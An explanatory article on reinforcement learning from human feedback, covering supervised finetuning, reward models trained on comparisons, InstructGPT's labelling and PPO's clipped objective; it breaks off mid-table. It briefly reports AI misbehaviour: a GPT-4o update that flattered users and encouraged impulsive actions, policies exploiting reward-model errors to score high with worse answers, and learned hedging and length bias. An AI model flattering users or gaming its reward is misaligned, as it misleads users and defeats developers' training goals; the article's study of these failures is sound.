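# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: reward models, critics and sample efficiency

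## How language models learn from demonstrations and from rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to give answers that people prefer. Usually, people compare answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict which answer they would choose, and the language model then trains on its own answers with the second model's scores as a guide. OpenAI used RLHF for InstructGPT in 2022 and, with small changes, for ChatGPT later that year. RLHF comes late in training, after the language model has learned from an enormous body of text, and usually from example answers too, by the simpler method of predicting what comes next.

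### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write as

$$p_\theta(s)=\prod_{t=1}^{k}p_\theta(s_t\mid s_{<t})$$

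Here $s_t$ is the token at position $t$, $s_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To generate text, the model draws one token from its distribution, appends it and repeats.

Pretraining adjusts $\theta$ on a very large collection of text to minimise $-\log p_\theta(s)$. For a single token, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, 0.69 when it is one half and 4.6 when it is one hundredth. The resulting model continues text well, but it may not answer a question. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book gives the example of a pretrained model that is given a question about the capital of France and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy.

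Supervised finetuning (SFT) fixes this by using the same loss on different text. For the prompt "What is 17 × 24?", a person or a stronger model might write the demonstration "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so the answer is 408." Training then raises the probability of each token of that answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the model gives "68" a probability of 0.25 after "17 × 4 =", the loss at that point is 1.39, and an update that raises the probability to 0.5 halves the loss. Every token in the answer provides a correction like this. The loss excludes the prompt's tokens because the aim is to train the model to answer questions, not to predict them.

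Learning from demonstrations requires someone to produce them, which is hard for many requests. For qualities like tone or harmlessness, no single answer is correct. Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one.

### Attempts and rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model receives a prompt without a worked answer, writes its own answer and gets back a number called the reward. Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24 and the model writes "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58, so the answer is 398". The reward is 0, which doesn't indicate that the first product was correct, that the second was wrong, or that it should have been 68. If the answer had ended in 408, the reward would have been 1, and an update rule called the policy gradient would have made the whole answer more likely.

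The vocabulary comes from older work on games and robots. The policy is the language model, seen as a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. An episode, or rollout, is one complete attempt from the prompt to the final token. The RLHF Book treats one prompt and one completion as a whole episode, whereas a game-playing agent would act and observe the result many times in an episode. Episodes get longer when a model uses tools. For example, a coding agent may run a dozen commands and read their output in one episode.

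*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) gives a finer-grained description of the same process. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the environment only appends that token to the state. The coarser description is enough when the reward applies to the whole answer, but assigning credit to individual tokens requires the finer one.

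Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, put the two objectives side by side. With the sign of the first turned round so that both are maximised, they read

$$\text{SFT:}\quad \max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y)\ \text{from}\ \mathcal{D}}\ \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

$$\text{RL:}\quad \max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\ \text{from}\ \mathcal{D},\ \ y\ \text{from}\ \pi_\theta}\ r(x,y)$$

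where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, $\mathcal{D}$ a fixed dataset and $r$ the reward. Much of the difference sits in the subscripts. In SFT the answer $y$ comes out of the dataset. In reinforcement learning it comes out of the policy as it stands at that moment.

Training is on-policy when the current policy produced the answers, and off-policy when they came from anywhere else, such as a person, a stronger model, a web page or, strictly, an earlier version of the same policy. The demonstration for 17 × 24 never contains the slip "58", so SFT gives the model no practice at recovering from it, and Jiang and colleagues note that such errors can compound as the model strays from the text it trained on. On-policy training covers the model's own mistakes, but it can only reward answers that the model produces.

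SFT is usually off-policy, but rejection sampling is a common exception. The policy generates several answers, a filter keeps the good ones, and SFT trains on those, so the model learns from its own text with a supervised loss.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) compares learning from demonstrations with learning from rewards, using a one-billion-parameter model and a shared set of maths questions. The standard SFT runs trained on one written solution per question. The reinforcement learning runs used no written solutions, and the policy instead received a reward for reaching the right final answer, plus a small reward for using the right format.

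### Where the reward comes from

Training a language model produces too many answers for a person to grade each one. Bansal and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of 512 prompts per batch, so a person would have to grade 16,384 answers before the next batch. The RLHF Book traces the idea of direct human grading to early work on simpler agents, such as an algorithm called COACH, in which people's praise and criticism directly adjusted the agent's updates.

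RLHF therefore normally uses a reward model in place of the grader. People judge a limited number of answers, a network learns to predict their judgements, and that network scores as many new answers as training requires.

An automatic check can also supply the reward. For 17 × 24, a short program compares the model's final number with the reference answer; for code, it runs unit tests. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) counts any answer equivalent to the reference answer as correct, so "408" and "four hundred and eight" could both pass. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term the RLHF Book dates to the autumn of 2024.

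In RLHF, human judgements of model answers determine the reward, either directly or through a reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check instead. This is not RLHF even when a person wrote the answer key, because nobody judged the policy's answers. Both methods can use the same update algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), so the algorithm does not distinguish them. A program can check the product of two numbers but not whether a letter of condolence is kind. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes RLVR as an improvement over RLHF because it needs no human feedback, which is too generous as a general claim. A check of the final answer also misses errors in the steps before it. A model that gets both steps of 17 × 24 wrong but reaches 408 by luck still receives the full reward.

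Developers often use both. According to the RLHF Book, the Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Tülu 3 with SFT on about a million examples, then on about a million preference pairs, then with RLVR on roughly ten thousand prompts. Some methods fit neither category well. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), from the company Cohere, a language model grades each answer against a checklist of requirements, so the reward comes from a learned model but is not based on human comparisons.

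### Two meanings of "sparse"

Sparse rewards are a common complaint in this literature, but "sparse" has more than one meaning. It can mean that the reward comes only at the end of the episode. *Thinking Machines* (2025) uses the word this way, and *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) applies this meaning to RLHF, where the reward model typically scores only the finished text and does not show which tokens were responsible for the score.

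"Sparse" can also mean that the reward is almost always zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run that trained a 14-billion-parameter model to fix real software bugs. Only about 5% of its rollouts passed any test, and the average reward was no higher at step 146 than at step 16. The run's reward was also sparse in the first sense, because it came at the end of an episode and could not show which of about ten commands had mattered.

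Rewards can be sparse because they come late or because they are rare. A reward model's score comes only once, at the end, but every answer gets one, and a wrong answer to 17 × 24, such as "398" with tidy working, can score above gibberish. A pass/fail test on a hard task gives rewards that are both late and rare. If the model usually gets 17 × 24 right, the same test gives rewards that are late but not rare. Rewards can also be rare without being late. *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes tasks in which a few actions along the way earn a reward and the rest earn nothing.

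Clay and colleagues trained models to produce one particular film quotation, at first rewarding only outputs that contained it exactly. A model that began with a success rate of about 3.5% learned the task after some 40 steps without progress. A smaller model that began at about 0.5% never learned it. The models differed in size as well as in starting rate, but models trained to avoid the quotation failed too. The researchers also tried a reward based on how many edits separated the output from the quotation. This reward still came only at the end, but it was higher for outputs closer to the quotation. They report that with sufficiently dense and correct rewards, a model can learn behaviour it almost never showed at the start.

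### What sample efficiency counts

Sample efficiency means improvement per unit of experience, and a good deal depends on the unit. When human labels are the scarce resource, researchers count those. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper, matched with fewer than 20,000 labels what a conventional RLHF run achieved with 200,000. (Their much-larger figure, a thousandfold gain at a million labels, is an extrapolation.)

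Counting episodes or computation can give a very different picture from counting human labels. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT using about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning prompts had no human labels, but that stage took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation for the largest model, compared with 4.9 for SFT. (One petaflop/s-day is the computation done in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second.) Both figures are small compared with the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to pretrain GPT-3.

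A method can reduce one requirement, such as labels, by increasing another, such as computation. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) collects labels only for prompts where an ensemble of reward models disagrees. On one small model, it used 31,500 labels, compared with 64,000 for Online DPO, a standard method, and scored better on an outside benchmark. But it samples twenty answers per prompt, while Online DPO samples two, and it also requires training and running the ensemble. The labels in this experiment came from a reward model instead of people, so they lack the noise of real human judgement.

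A graph can mislead about sample efficiency if its horizontal axis shows training steps or questions rather than generated answers. *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026) compares its own method, POPO, with DAPO, which generates surplus answers at every step. Both look fast when plotted against training steps, but POPO typically needs about 30% as many generated answers (rollouts) as DAPO for comparable results. Bansal and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied the number of answers per question. The policy improved faster per training question with 64 answers, but reached comparable accuracy with much less computation when it generated 5. Each answer counts as a separate episode, so 64 answers to one question are 64 episodes.

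*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) proposes counting the total cost of reaching a given quality. This is sensible for an engineer with a budget, but the result depends on the relative price of human labor and computation. Any comparison with SFT has the same problem, because a demonstration may require an expert's time while an episode requires mainly computation.

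*Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2026) describes poor sample efficiency as a known weakness of RLVR on problems where correct rollouts are rare. The broader claim is that when the reward comes only at the end, a policy learns less from one episode of reinforcement learning than from one demonstration in supervised finetuning, and that this gap grows as the pass rate, the probability that the policy's answer succeeds, falls towards zero.

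## The reward model trained on human comparisons

A reward model learns from examples of human judgement. Developers usually collect these by showing a person two or more answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They could ask for a mark out of ten instead, but raters use scales differently. One might give a decent letter of condolence a 6 and another an 8, and the same person may mark more harshly after reading fifty letters. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) compares the two methods. A perfectly consistent rater would convey more with marks, because a mark out of 100 can take a hundred values and a comparison only two. Real raters are less consistent, and in the paper's experiments on a variety of tasks, marks were often considerably noisier per judgement than comparisons. Comparisons gave better estimates when their own noise was low enough.

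*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) also found that people gave more consistent comparisons than scores. The paper then tested whether comparisons help even when the judge makes no errors, using a program that had access to the true reward. For simulated robots, learning from the program's comparisons worked much better than learning from its scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. For Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

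Anyone can see whether a one-legged robot has fallen over, even though nobody can easily demonstrate how it should move its joints. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) also object that the supervised loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, since both are tokens that differ from the target. A person comparing two summaries can treat the invented fact as the serious error.

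### From comparisons to scores

A comparison yields a winner, but reinforcement learning needs a number. The usual bridge is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of answer $A$ beating answer $B$ on prompt $x$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A\ \text{beats}\ B\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

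The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

Suppose the reward model gives $A$ a score of 3 and $B$ a score of 2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a rater picks $A$ is $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. If the rater does pick $A$, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, which is 0.31. The gradient of that loss with respect to the difference has size $1-0.73=0.27$, and the update uses it to push the two scores further apart. If the rater picks $B$ instead, the loss is 1.31 and the gradient, now of size 0.73, pushes the scores together. Training therefore corrects the model most where its prediction was most wrong:

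| Score of A minus score of B | Predicted chance that A wins | Loss if the rater picks A | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If 73 raters in 100 pick $A$, the loss is lowest when the reward model scores $A$ about 1 point above $B$. At that difference, the upward push from raters who picked $A$ (0.73 × 0.27) cancels the downward push from those who picked $B$ (0.27 × 0.73). The difference measures how reliably people choose $A$, which is not quite how much better they think it is. If every rater prefers $A$, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, whether they prefer it slightly or find $B$ appalling.

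The comparisons also do not determine how scores for different prompts relate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding any fixed amount to the scores of all answers to one prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Scores of 3 and 2 for two answers to "What is 17 × 24?" fit the data exactly as well as scores of 103 and 102. Raters only compare answers to the same prompt, so a higher score for a multiplication than for a letter of condolence does not show that the multiplication is better. Developers usually shift all scores by one constant to set a convenient zero, but this does not make scores comparable across prompts.

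The reward model is normally a language model with a new final layer. This layer outputs one number for the whole prompt and answer, instead of a probability for every possible next token. Liu and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which the language model condenses the text into a list of features (4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta) and the score is a weighted sum of them. Fitting the weights is then logistic regression on the differences between two answers' features. In practice, training adjusts the rest of the network too.

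The Bradley-Terry form is more a convenient assumption than a law of human choice. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it as a special case of a broader family of models, under particular assumptions about how scores vary. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, and propose training it with standard binary classifiers instead. A correct ranking is enough to pick the best of several answers, but a policy gradient also uses the sizes of the scores, so two reward models that rank every answer identically can still train different policies.

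### Robots, games and summaries

Researchers had worked on learning from human ratings and rankings for years before 2017, when Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind extended the approach to deep neural networks. Raters watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one in three to five seconds. A reward model learned from these choices while the agent trained against the model's latest version.

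On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons per game, were mixed. The agent matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some, but with human raters it never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

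The raters saw at most 0.55% of an Atari run, since 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover no more than 275,000 of its 50 million time steps. The researchers estimated that such a run cost about $25 in computation and $36 in human labor, and concluded that reducing the number of labels further would soon make little difference. That was true of Atari agents in 2017, but label savings matter more when raters have to read two long answers, which takes far longer than the five seconds or so needed to compare two clips.

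Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using language models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. They collected 64,832 comparisons, which took thousands of hours of labelling, and reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The team could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations, so the experiment does not show what the same labelling effort would have achieved with supervised finetuning.

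"Learning to summarize from human feedback" also measured how reward models improve with scale, using seven models trained on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on unseen comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, eight times as many comparisons would add a little over three points.

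### InstructGPT's labels and reward model

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues moved from a single task to the variety of tasks that customers requested. Nearly half the prompts for the reward model were requests for a piece of writing and another 11% were for brainstorming, so most had no correct answer to check against. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. It chose them with a screening test that measured how closely they agreed with researchers' rankings, how well they spotted sensitive content and how well they answered delicate prompts themselves.

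The first step was supervised finetuning on demonstrations. The training set had 12,725 prompts, of which contractors wrote 11,295 because early customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions. The demonstrations averaged 38 tokens on the contractors' prompts and 88 on the customers'. OpenAI trained on them for 16 passes. The loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after the first pass, but human ratings and reward model scores kept improving, so the team used the reward model's score to choose the final supervised model.

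In the second step, contractors ranked answers to 33,207 training prompts, four-fifths of them from customers. For each prompt they saw between 4 and 9 answers, mostly from supervised models. They rated each answer's quality from 1 to 7, noted problems such as invented facts, and then put the answers in order. The reward model trained only on the order. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $\binom{K}{2}=K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 pairs for 4 answers and 36 for 9, and the loss averages over them:

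$$\text{loss}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the contractor ranked higher in a pair, $y_l is the one ranked lower, and $\theta$ now stands for the reward model's parameters. Suppose the reward model currently gives four answers, ranked from best to worst, scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1. The six pairwise differences are 1, 1.5, 3, 0.5, 2 and 1.5, and the average loss is 0.23. The second and third answers, whose scores differ by only 0.5, account for about a third of the total loss.

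OpenAI first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, but the reward model overfitted within a single pass. Each answer in a ranking of 9 appears in 8 pairs, so one pass in effect trained the model on the same text eight times. OpenAI then treated all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element, so that they contribute to the same update. This also saves computation, because the network scores each of the 9 answers once instead of scoring two answers for each of the 36 pairs. Each batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs, and training stopped after one pass through the data.

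OpenAI used one reward model with 6 billion parameters to train policies of every size, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower loss, but their training was less stable. This instability was a greater problem because the reward model also supplied the starting parameters for the critic, the network that predicts reward partway through an answer. Running a reward model and critic of that size alongside the policy would also have required much more compute. Before reinforcement learning began, OpenAI shifted the reward model's scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

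### What the reward model saves

The 31,144 unlabelled prompts used for reinforcement learning came from customers. In each training run, the policy wrote 256,000 answers to them, about eight per prompt, and the reward model scored each answer. RLHF uses many of these episodes because they are easier to obtain than human labels.

Contractors ranked 4 to 9 answers for each of 33,207 prompts to train InstructGPT's reward model, or between 133,000 and 299,000 answers in total. The policy produced about as many in one run of reinforcement learning, so the reward model saved only a limited amount of human work on a single run. Much of the benefit came from reusing the reward model for three sizes of policy and for repeated runs with different settings. It also removed the wait for people between the 500 batches of each run.

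Developers get more information from each label when they choose the comparisons carefully. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses a fixed set of comparisons, from online RLHF, which keeps collecting them as the policy changes. Liu and colleagues give a formula for how much one comparison contributes to estimating the reward model's weights. This contribution grows with the difference between the two answers' features and with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the first answer wins. If both answers are equally likely to win, $p(1-p)$ is 0.25. If the first answer has a 99% chance of winning, it is 0.0099, so with equal feature differences the evenly matched comparison contributes about 25 times as much.

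Finding useful comparisons requires an estimate of where the reward model is unsure. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which they disagreed most, but on some tasks this did worse than choosing clips at random. More recently, Asghari and colleagues achieved a tenfold reduction in labels with an online method that updates the reward model and the policy as choices arrive. The method uses a network designed to represent uncertainty about the reward and chooses comparisons that should be informative. It also adds a small positive amount to every reinforcement signal, so the reduction does not come only from choosing better comparisons.

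### When raters disagree

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, who had produced no training data and taken no screening test, agreed on 77.3%. This disagreement limits the measured accuracy of any reward model. If raters judge independently and agree 72.6% of the time, a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would match a single rater about 73% of the time if disagreement is concentrated in near-ties, and about 84% if it is spread evenly across comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons from four-fifths of the contractors, the models predicted those contractors' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the remaining contractors' choices with 69.6%. The models were therefore close to the limit, and they had learned more than the individual preferences of the contractors who supplied their training data.

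The standard model treats disagreement as noise around a shared opinion. Liu and colleagues describe a common refinement that multiplies the score difference by a reliability number $\beta$ for each rater. When the scores differ by 1, a careful rater with $\beta=2$ picks the better answer 88% of the time, and a careless one with $\beta=0.5$ picks it 62% of the time. The refinement makes careless raters' choices count for less, but one number per rater cannot represent someone who is expert in law and bad at coding.

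Even reliable raters can want different things. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer a blunt answer and 40% always prefer a gentle one. The best-fitting score difference is 0.41 in favor of bluntness, a mild preference that none of them holds. If the developer hires enough raters who prefer gentle answers to make them the majority, the sign flips. A single score also cannot represent a group whose majority prefers $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$.

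Most InstructGPT comparisons were labeled by only one contractor, to save money, so the data could not show which prompts people disagreed on. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to the preferences of a specific group working from OpenAI's instructions, and do not claim that it represents users in general. Newer datasets record who the raters are. PRISM, which Liu and colleagues use as their running example, has feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on 21 language models. Researchers have used such information to fit reward models for individuals or subgroups. With more data of this kind, a developer can learn that two groups disagree, but someone still has to decide whether the policy should follow the average, the majority or the particular user.

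### Traits that raters reward by accident

A reward model learns whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones, including traits nobody intended to reward. InstructGPT, for example, often hedged. When someone asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict the outcome accurately and listed the many factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came partly from their instructions to contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims. They think contractors therefore tended to favor hedged answers, and the reward model learned the pattern. They did not test this explanation by changing the instructions.

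Stiennon and colleagues measured the reward model's bias toward length directly. They asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether others preferred the edited versions. When an edit shortened the summary, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The bias carried over to the policy, which learned to write longer summaries. Length accounted for about a third of the larger policy's advantage over its supervised counterpart. After a correction for length, people still preferred the larger policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

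Instructions to labelers can also set a priority that the developer later changes. While collecting InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so the policy was judged by a different standard from the one used to train the reward model.

Flattery is a more recent case. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that the changes had weakened the primary reward signal.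 A thumbs-up rates one answer rather than comparing two, but it shares the problem that people sometimes approve of an answer because it is pleasant to read.

### Answers unlike the training data

The reward model is trained on one set of answers and then used to score another. The two sets are similar at first, because the policy starts out close to the models that wrote the answers for comparison. As training changes the policy, it produces more answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Liu and colleagues point out that accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor measure of how well the reward model scores these new answers, since those comparisons come from the original set. Errors on kinds of answers that the policy doesn't produce are harmless, but if the reward model scores such answers too highly, training can lead the policy to produce them.

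Christiano and colleagues saw this when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. The early clips presumably showed many lost points and few long rallies, so the reward model captured only part of the game. Collecting comparisons throughout training avoided the problem.

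Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward models generalized well to new subject matter. The larger one had trained only on Reddit posts, yet it agreed with people on 66.5% of comparisons between summaries of news articles, close to the 66.9% rate at which people agreed with each other. Agreement was lower, at 62%, on pairs of summaries from the trained policy. Some of that drop may be because these summaries had become more alike, which makes them harder for people to tell apart too. But these are the pairs that matter for further training, and a policy that trains long enough against a fixed reward model can end up with high scores and worse answers.

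One precaution is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the reward, measured by how much several reward models disagree. For example, the models might give one answer an average score of 3.0 with a spread of about 2 points, and another an average of 2.5 with a spread of only 0.2. Subtracting the spread leaves 1.0 and 2.3, so the policy learns to favor the second answer. The method works only if the models disagree where they are wrong, and models trained on the same raters' comparisons may all share those raters' preference for long answers.

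### Rubrics and written judgements

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 replaces the single learned score with explicit criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each prompt comes with a weighted checklist, and the reward depends on which items the answer satisfies. A verifiable reward is the special case where the checklist has one item, such as "the final number is 408".

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version in which a language model judges whether each item is met, and some items describe faults. The reward is the total absolute weight of the virtues present and the faults absent, divided by the total absolute weight of all items. For a letter of condolence, a rubric might give weight 2 to mentioning the person who died, 1 to offering specific help and −1 to giving unwanted advice. A letter that mentions the person, offers no specific help and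 gives no advice earns (2 + 0 + 1)/4, or 0.75.

Rubrics make accidental rewards easier to find. If hedging earns credit, a developer can look for the rubric item responsible, whereas an ordinary reward model spreads the preference across billions of parameters. Rubrics can also add detail to the reward when an answer key exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes mathematics rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning even when the final answer is correct. It also reports an experiment in which combining verifiable rewards for questions with definite answers and rubric rewards for open-ended ones worked better than using either type alone.

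The checklist is still only a proxy for what people want, however, and the language model that applies it sometimes passes items it should fail and fails items it should pass. A rubric can be used for every answer to its prompt, but each new prompt needs a new rubric. A reward model trained on comparisons, by contrast, can score answers to prompts it has never seen. If a language model writes the rubrics, its judgement replaces that of the human raters.

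A generative reward model writes out an assessment before giving its verdict. *Open Rubric System* (2026) combines this with the older practice of comparing answers. A language model compares two answers using criteria adapted to the pair and guided by general principles, and a separate step combines the verdicts into a reward. This keeps the advantage of comparisons over scores, but the model must generate text for every verdict, whereas a conventional reward model makes one pass over an answer.

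Language models can also supply ordinary preference labels, a method known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Liu and colleagues cite results in which it matched human feedback on summarisation and dialogue at much lower cost. The model's biases then replace those of human raters, and collecting more labels does not average them out, because every label comes from the same model. Many developers therefore keep some human comparisons as a reference, and recent statistical work combines many cheap, biased AI labels with a small set of careful human labels.

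## How the policy is trained against the reward model

A reward model can score any answer, and the policy gradient uses the answer and its score to calculate how to change the policy's parameters so that later answers score higher.

### The policy gradient

For a prompt $x$, the expected reward is the sum over all possible answers of each answer's probability times its reward. Only the probabilities depend on the policy's parameters $\theta$, so

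$$\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The last step uses the fact that the gradient of a logarithm is $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$. Nobody could compute a sum over every possible answer, but the final expression is an average over answers drawn from the policy, so a developer can estimate it from a sample. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward gives the usual form:

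$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\mathbb{E}_{y\ \text{from}\ \pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The policy update uses the gradient of the policy's log-probability, not of the reward, so the reward can come from anything that returns a number, including a unit test or a person. This is useful because text is discrete, and the token "58" can't be moved slightly towards "68" to see whether the score improves.

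The baseline $b$ adds no bias because the policy's probabilities always sum to 1. The average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over the policy's answers is $\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is the gradient of 1, or zero. The baseline's average contribution to the gradient is $b$ times this average, so it is also zero as long as $b$ does not depend on which answer the policy wrote.

The baseline changes how noisy the gradient estimate is. Suppose two answers are equally likely and score 11 and 10, and that raising a parameter increases the log-probability of the first at a rate of 0.5 and decreases that of the second at the same rate. Without a baseline, sampling the first answer gives a gradient of 5.5 and sampling the second gives −5. The average, 0.25, is correct, but half of the samples have the wrong sign. With a baseline of 10.5, both samples give exactly 0.25. In real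 problems the noise never cancels completely, but a baseline close to the expected reward usually removes a lot of it. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. The baseline can come from a critic or from the average reward of several answers.

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so in the simplest version a single advantage scales the update to every token. SFT uses the same gradient, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, with a weight of 1 on each demonstration. If the policy gets 17 × 24 wrong because it wrote "17 × 4 = 58", a negative advantage also lowers the probability of the correct step "17 × 20 = 340". That step also appears in correct answers, where a positive advantage raises its probability, so the errors tend to cancel over many samples.

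### One step of PPO

The formula holds only for the policy that wrote the answers, so strictly the policy should write new ones after every update. This is wasteful because generating text takes a lot of computation. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* so that one batch of answers could support several updates. They had found that repeated updates with the plain formula often damaged the policy.

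A PPO step starts with the policy writing answers to a batch of prompts and recording the probability it gave each token. The reward model scores the answers, and subtracting the baseline gives an advantage $\hat A_t$ for each token. The algorithm then computes the ratio of the token's current probability to its recorded one,

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

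and adjusts the parameters to increase the clipped objective:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \bar\rho_t\hat A_t\big)\big]$$

Here $\bar\rho_t$ is the clipped ratio. It equals $\rho_t$ when that lies between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and otherwise it equals the nearer of those two limits. A common choice is $\epsilon=0.2$, which gives limits of 0.8 and 1.2. After one or more passes over the batch, the algorithm discards the batch and the updated policy generates new answers.

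Suppose the policy gave the token "68" a probability of 0.25 in a correct answer to 17 × 24, and the token's advantage is +0.5. If earlier updates on the same batch have raised the probability to 0.28, the ratio is 1.12 and the objective is 0.56, and a further rise in probability would still increase the objective. If the probability has reached 0.35, the ratio is 1.4, the unclipped term is 0.70 and the clipped term is 0.60. The objective is the smaller of the two terms, so it stays at 0.60 however much further the probability rises, and the gradient for that token is zero.

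The minimum matters when the policy has moved in the wrong direction, as the table shows for $\epsilon=0.2$:

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Objective | Effect on the token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1.4 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | None |
| +0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Pushes it up |
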